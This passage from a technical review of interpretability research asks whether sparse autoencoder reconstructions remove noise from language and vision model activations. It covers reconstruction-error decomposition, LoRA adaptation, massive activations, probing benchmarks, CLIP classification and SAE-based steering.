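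In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error, which they call "dark matter", in larger models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They found that a surprising amount of this error can be predicted from the original activation $x$.

Researchers fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ from $x$, using about 150,000 activations. On 97,000 other activations, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

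At first this seems to count against noise, which one might expect to be unpredictable. But suppose an SAE returned exactly the clean activation, so that its error consisted only of noise. In a direction where the clean signal has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a linear fit would still predict this share of the noise:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{v + \sigma^2}$$

If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal in some direction, a linear function of $x$ can predict 90% of the noise's variance, because most of the variation in $x$ along that direction is noise. Linear prediction alone therefore can't separate noise from missing features.

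Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, $Bx$, which the fit predicts, and the remainder, which they call the nonlinear error. As the SAEs got wider at a fixed sparsity, the linear part shrank but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they tested. They infer that the linear part contains features that a larger SAE would learn, and that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer of them. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret.

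The nonlinear error is the most plausible place to look for noise. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of their SAEs levelled off above zero as the dictionary grew, and they speculated that the remaining error might be something dense, such as Gaussian noise.

The next experiment tested this fairly directly. In layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction before running the later layers. Adding back only the linear part gives

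$$\hat{x} + Bx = x - (e - Bx)$$

which is the original activation minus the nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error were harmful noise, the loss should have fallen below that of the intact model. Instead it stayed above, and restoring the linear part removed a share of the SAE's rise in loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The same held when they restored only the nonlinear part. The linear part may have mattered slightly more than its size predicted.

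These are averages over many directions, so some harmful noise could still be mixed in with useful content. The nonlinear part may also contain the SAE's own mistakes, which the abstract of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calls "introduced error". Restoring the nonlinear part would then lower the loss by cancelling those mistakes, so the lower loss wouldn't show whether the original activation contained noise.

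A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main source of such mistakes. The researchers replaced it with a slower search that chose the latents separately for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Predicting the nonlinear error from SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the network worked better and explained 4 to 14% of it.

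### Letting the model adjust

A cleaner activation might still raise the loss, because the later layers may depend on the average size or direction of what the SAE removes. Retraining those layers with the SAE in place should reduce this problem.

Chen and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of fine-tuning a model. It leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

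$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

The researchers kept the SAE fixed and trained $A$ and $B$ to bring the model's outputs back towards those of the intact model. Only these additions change during training, so the method adjusts a small fraction of the model's parameters.

Adapting the language model to Google's earlier Gemma Scope SAEs removed 30 to 55% of the rise in loss they caused, after training on only 15 million tokens. The percentage reduction was greatest for the sparsest SAEs and for larger models. The researchers' own SAE for Gemma-2-2B had raised the loss from 2.476 to about 2.60, and adaptation lowered it to about 2.55. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE achieved much of the improvement.

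Part of the harm from substitution occurs because the later layers aren't adapted to the reconstruction. The rest may be information that the SAE lost, but it could also shrink with more training, because the adapters were still improving when training ended and larger ones did better. For the TopK SAEs, the researchers also adapted layers before the SAE, so some of the improvement may have come from the model producing activations that were easier to reconstruct.

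The experiment can't show whether an adapted model with an SAE would have a lower loss than the intact one, because its training objective rewards copying the intact model. Even perfect training would only reach the original loss of 2.476. To test denoising, researchers would need to train adapters on next-token prediction in two copies of the model, one with the SAE and one without. If the copy with the SAE reached a lower loss, the difference would be hard to attribute to fine-tuning, since both copies would be fine-tuned. No one seems to have run this comparison.

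Adaptation also cut the loss with several SAEs at once in Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. Much of the collapse therefore came from layers and SAEs receiving activations unlike those they were trained on.

### Lost content behind a high score

SAEs for language models often explain more than 99% of the variance in activations, yet they still raise the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* offers an explanation. In the middle layers of the ten language models it covers, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because early layers write a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain tokens. These values create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to when nothing else is relevant.

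An SAE that copies this one direction well gets a high score even if it misses much of everything else. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the other variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97, so the ratio is about 33. An SAE that explains 99.6% of GPT-2's total variance would miss about 13% of the remaining 3% of the variance outside $w_1$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the corresponding remainder unexplained.

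The size of this effect differs among public SAEs. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for *Qwen-Scope*. But the Qwen SAEs were trained without extreme activations, and excluding about 0.8% of activations from the test lowered the ratio to about 1.03. For the earlier Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the ratio was at most 1.05, so the effect barely changes the experiments by Engels and Chen and their colleagues.

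The missing variance could still be noise, and the same paper's attempted fix helps test this. The fix removes the dominant direction before the activation enters the SAE and adds it back unchanged afterwards, which frees the active latents to represent the rest of the activation. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for features partly aligned with the dominant direction whenever it processed a massive activation.

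With the fix, the SAEs reproduced more of the remaining variance in every model, reducing its reconstruction error by up to 33.9%. In the models where one direction dominated, substituting the reconstructions also harmed predictions up to 44% less. If the missing variance had been mostly harmful noise, reproducing more of it should have raised the loss. This evidence is somewhat confounded, because the new SAEs also pass the dominant direction through exactly, which alone could improve the predictions.

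### Why vision models might be different

One likely reason the results differ is how closely each test matches the model's training. The vision experiments tested CLIP and DINO on ImageNet's classes, which neither model was trained to predict. But a language model is usually tested on the same next-token loss it was trained to minimise, on similar text, so training has already removed the errors that were easiest to correct.

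The SAE's training data usually match the model's too. For example, McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for the base Gemma 3 models on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining text. The domain explanation proposed for Fry's result is therefore unlikely to apply to such SAEs.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether these matches account for the difference. Researchers could train SAEs on a narrow kind of text, such as legal contracts, and check whether a general language model predicts contracts better with the SAEs' reconstructions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar experiment, done for a different purpose, that trained SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia articles and tested them on other Wikipedia articles. Substituting the reconstructions still made the models' predictions worse. A narrow dataset is therefore not enough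 to lower the loss, though Wikipedia is much more varied than 1,000 image classes.

Another possible reason is that predicting text depends on many rare features. Suppose a feature for one person raises the probability of their surname from 0.1% to 50% whenever it is the next word. Dropping the feature adds $\ln 500$, or 6.2, to the loss at that word. If this happens once per 1,000 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.006, and twenty such features would account for the entire rise of 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B. But if the feature made up 10% of the variance on the tokens where it appeared, dropping it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the unexplained variance of the reconstruction.

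Sorting images into 1,000 classes needs fewer distinctions than predicting the next token, and an SAE can drop a rare feature without affecting the loss unless that feature separates two of the classes. This explanation is also mostly untested. Gurnee's finding that the SAE's excess effect was unrelated to a token's frequency counts against the simplest version, in which rare words cause most of the damage. But a rare feature can be active on a common word, so his result doesn't rule out the explanation. A better test would group tokens by how rare their active features are and measure the rise in loss for each group.

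Some information in text may also be hard to represent with few latents. Gurnee pointed out that GPT-2 uses about 20 dimensions to represent a token's position, so an SAE might need about 20 active latents to record where a token is. He suggested that a model may do better with a noisy version of all its features than with an accurate version of only some. CLIP's class token has no position in the image to record, but researchers haven't tested whether this makes its activations easier to compress.

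The best vision results come from replacing a single token near the end of the network, while most language experiments replace every token, often in a middle layer. Gurnee tested part of this difference and found that replacing only one token didn't remove the SAE's excess effect, and that the SAEs raised GPT-2's loss in the late layers as well as the early ones.

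## Whether sparse codes improve probes, classifiers and steering

If an SAE removes noise, it should also help with other tasks that use activations, especially where noise does the most harm. For example, cleaner inputs should help a classifier that has few training examples, has some wrong training labels, or is tested on data that differ from its training data. Researchers have tried SAEs in all these situations. Some train a classifier on the code, while others use the reconstruction, either unchanged or after editing some latents. Tests of unchanged reconstructions are the most relevant to the loss, because those produced the falls in CLIP's and DINO's loss.

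Results for the code are also relevant, because a linear classifier on the reconstruction can be rewritten as one on the code. If the classifier's weights are $w$, then

$$w^\top \hat{x} = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top w)^\top f + w^\top b_{\text{dec}}$$

A linear classifier trained on the full code should do at least as well as one trained on the reconstruction if there are enough labels. With few labels, the classifier trained on the code may overfit, because the code has many more entries than the reconstruction.

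### Probes in language models

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse codes with probes on the original activations in 113 yes-or-no tasks. They used activations at the last token of each text, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

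For each task, the researchers found the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, kept 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. The competing probes used the original activations and included logistic regression, regression on principal components, and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

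Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have favoured SAEs through luck. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

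They then made the tasks harder, as the denoising explanation would recommend:

| Difficulty | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No advantage over logistic regression on the original activations |
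| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, some in another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

With very few labels, the choice of latents is unreliable. One of the SAEs has 16,384 latents, of which about 400 are active on a typical token. Given one positive and one negative example, hundreds of latents may be active only on the positive one, and it is hard to tell from two labels which of them matter. Any benefit from cleaner activations has to outweigh this problem.

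In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", first in English sentences and then in French ones. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE had learned a latent for the English words rather than the concept, and removing noise wouldn't fix that fault in its dictionary. On this task and one other, dropping latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC on shifted data by at most 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

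Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Their SAE probes did worse than linear probes on the original activations, which is partly why the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

The effect of sparsity is also evidence against the denoising explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, while the dictionary's width hardly mattered. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, likewise found that a wider Gemma SAE with an L0 of 259 did worse than a narrower one with an L0 of 408. The sparser SAEs probably lost information that the probes needed. If they had mainly discarded extra noise, their codes should have been at least as useful.

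### Exceptions and objections

SAE probes did do much better than a baseline in one test with wrong labels. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. The researchers then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the votes. On the sentences where the vote and label differed, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did much better than logistic regression on the original activations.

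However, all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A probe with one latent has few ways to fit the mistakes in its training labels, and this would help it even if the activations contained no noise. Logistic regression on the original activations also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier result by Bricken and others at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Those probes used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token probes on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. When they added a competing probe that could use the original activations from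 all the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

These comparisons are somewhat uncertain for real models because nobody knows the models' true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem with artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression probes on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Most of the information was therefore easy to read from the original activations, despite any interference between features. However, the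 probes had the advantage of being trained on the true labels.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from such experiments. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing from its code, might not give probes that generalise much better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable but a large one suggests the SAEs haven't found the right concepts.

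In the same discussion, another commenter argued that SAE probes start at a disadvantage because the code contains less information than the activation and is almost a linear function of it. The code does contain less information, but calling it almost linear leaves out the step that matters for denoising, in which the encoder sets weak readings to zero. This step lets a linear probe on the code ignore interference that a linear probe on the activation would have to include. The experiments suggest that this advantage is usually too small to make up for the information the code loses.

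*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives another argument for sparse coding by showing that ordinary linear probes can also fail on shifted data. In its example, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe for concept 1 can partly rely on concept 2, and this shortcut fails when concepts 1 and 3 appear together. The problem arises when there are more concepts than dimensions. The paper reports that SAEs fail this test too, so it suggests keeping sparse coding but looking for a better way to do it.

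These probing results don't predict whether a reconstruction will lower a model's loss. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that the newer ones were not better for probing by a statistically significant margin, even though they had improved the downstream loss. A probe on 16 or 128 latents also leaves out most of the reconstruction the model would receive. Training the same probe on $x$ and on the unchanged $\hat{x}$, with the same small number of labels, would test denoising more directly.

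### Classifying images from the code

Results from vision models are more encouraging. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final image embeddings of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, an older vision model that isn't a transformer. They then used labelled ImageNet photographs to train one linear classifier on the SAE codes and another on the original embeddings. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet and on four datasets with the same kinds of classes: new photographs (V2), sketches, photographs chosen to fool classifiers (A), and paintings, cartoons and other art (R).

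The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the code instead of the original embedding:

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.61 | +0.46 | +1.20 | +3.64 | −8.84 |
| CLIP | +2.18 | +2.38 | +0.33 | −2.51 | −1.77 |
| ResNet | −1.86 | −2.23 | −3.38 | −2.39 | −4.13 |

Olson and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SAEs improve generalisation to new kinds of images. The sparse code was more accurate than the original embedding in five of the twelve tests on shifted data and less accurate in the other seven. Averaged over the four shifted datasets, it did worse for all three models. The clearest gains were for CLIP on ImageNet and on the new photographs most like it.

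Sparsity may be responsible for those gains. Classifiers trained on codes from SAEs without a sparsity penalty were about as accurate as those trained on the original embeddings, so a larger code alone didn't help. This is the strongest evidence here that sparsity can make an embedding easier to classify. However, the researchers trained all the classifiers with the same settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the baseline. The sparse codes may have suited those settings better.

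The SAEs were trained on ImageNet, so the gains could also come from removing features irrelevant to ImageNet rather than noise. This would fit the drop in ResNet's accuracy. According to Olson and colleagues, ResNet had been trained only on ImageNet, so it probably had fewer irrelevant features to remove. But the three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Unchanged reconstructions and built-in sparsity

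*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the loss experiments. Qin and colleagues used the unchanged reconstruction of the class token from one of Prisma's SAEs for the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, and measured how well the model classified images without further training. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet. It also fell on all six more specialised datasets, including by 0.5 points on pet breeds and 3.8 points on flowers. They attribute these drops to imperfect reconstruction.

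This counts against the idea that the reconstruction gives CLIP a generally better embedding. But the test probably didn't use the TopK SAE that lowered the loss most in Prisma, because that SAE always has 64 active latents and the tested one averaged 916 on ImageNet. The loss can also fall while accuracy drops, and Qin and colleagues don't report the loss. Running the same accuracy test on the TopK SAE would be a simple, useful check.

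In the paper's main experiment, Qin and colleagues built sparsity into CLIP from the start. They widened the final embedding to 55,296 entries, added a ReLU, and trained the model with CLIP's usual objective and no reconstruction loss. In a larger model, about 365 entries (0.66%) were active on a typical image. That model's average accuracy on six general classification datasets was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

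The other results were mixed. Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 78.0% to 77.1%, and the sparse model was worse at finding the image that matched a caption. In smaller experiments, forcing sparsity from the start with TopK or an L1 penalty worked much worse than letting it develop gradually with ReLU. As with Li and colleagues' vision transformer, a sparse representation can be about as accurate as a dense one if the network trains with it, an advantage that an SAE inserted after training lacks.

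### Noise in steering directions

Steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. To find a vector for flattery, researchers might collect flattering and non-flattering answers and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. This vector may also contain unrelated differences between the groups, such as subject matter or length.

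Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to reduce these unrelated differences:

1. Encode the activations of the positive and negative examples.
2. Score each latent by the difference between its average values in the two groups, giving a lower score to latents that vary a lot within a group.
3. Multiply the highest-scoring latents by a factor $m$, between 10 and 100, and leave the others unchanged.
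4. Decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error.
5. Calculate the steering direction from these altered activations.

The fourth step shows how this differs from the denoising proposed for CLIP. If $S$ is the set of chosen latents, and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, the altered activation is

$$x' = x + (m - 1)\sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j$$

The method keeps all of $x$, including the full reconstruction error, and strengthens the chosen latents, so everything else matters relatively less. The "noise" in the paper's title is mostly real features of the examples that are unrelated to the concept, and the labels determine which latents count as relevant.

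Zhao and colleagues tested the directions on six concepts, including flattery and willingness to accept changes to one's goals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method improved steering in all twelve comparisons, six with directions from group averages and six with directions from linear probes. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the gains of 2 to 16 percentage points represent one to eight more successful answers. On Gemma-2-2B, the method did better in seven comparisons, worse in one and the same in four.

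The method also has more settings to tune than the baselines. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried seven numbers of chosen latents and five values of $m$, and the paper lists no separate prompts for selecting among them. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking the best of many attempts. They also strengthened the latents that the method had not chosen, which usually made steering worse. This supports their choice of latents but doesn't show that the others represent noise, since strengthening an irrelevant feature would also make steering worse.

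*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses written explanations of the latents to identify irrelevant ones, subtracts their directions from the steering vector, and adds the directions of useful latents that the original examples missed. This method also depends on a person or another model to decide what is relevant to the task.

### Suppressing chosen latents in CLIP

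In their steering paper, Joseph and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy by switching off latents for misleading features. In one test, CLIP had to classify people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, as male or female, and hair colour could mislead it. The researchers compared photographs of people with and without blond hair, then set the latents that were more active on the blond group to zero. They used labelled validation images to decide how much more active a latent had to be.

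They used the same procedure on Waterbirds, where each bird appears in front of water or land and the background can suggest the wrong type of bird. The third test involved typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on an object to fool the model. For these, they found latents that became more active when they added text to ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy before and after they suppressed the chosen latents:

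| Test | Original CLIP | With latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 77.78% | 81.11% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.43% | 24.61% |
| Typographic attacks, RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| Typographic attacks, PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Typographic attacks, Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset | 54% | 79% |

The CelebA and Waterbirds figures are for the best layers and SAEs, so they probably overstate the gain. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a test of 180 images per group, which would make the improvement only six images. When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by up to 4% in other groups, accuracy in the worst group reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. The gain on the last typographic dataset is too large to be explained by selection alone.

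As a control, they also suppressed randomly chosen latents, which left accuracy almost unchanged. With the TopK SAEs that had 64 active latents, CelebA accuracy in this control exactly matched the original model's at every layer. Those SAEs did not capture a substantial part of the variance, so replacing the activations with their reconstructions would probably have changed at least a few predictions. The researchers may have added the reconstruction error back, as Zhao and colleagues did. Either way, the control is no evidence that passing CelebA images through the SAE was enough to improve accuracy.

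The improvements came from reconstructions that the researchers edited using their knowledge of each task. Blond hair, watery backgrounds and written words are real features of the images, not noise. The denoising explanation requires the SAE to remove something harmful without anyone editing its latents. Here the SAE had represented the harmful features in its latents, so the researchers could find them and switch them off. An unedited reconstruction would have passed many of those features on to the rest of CLIP.

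These experiments support one part of the rival explanation based on irrelevant features, since they show that removing real but misleading information can make CLIP more accurate. But the same information may be misleading on one test and useful on another. Suppressing 495 latents associated with text reduced the errors CLIP made because of words written on objects, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points.
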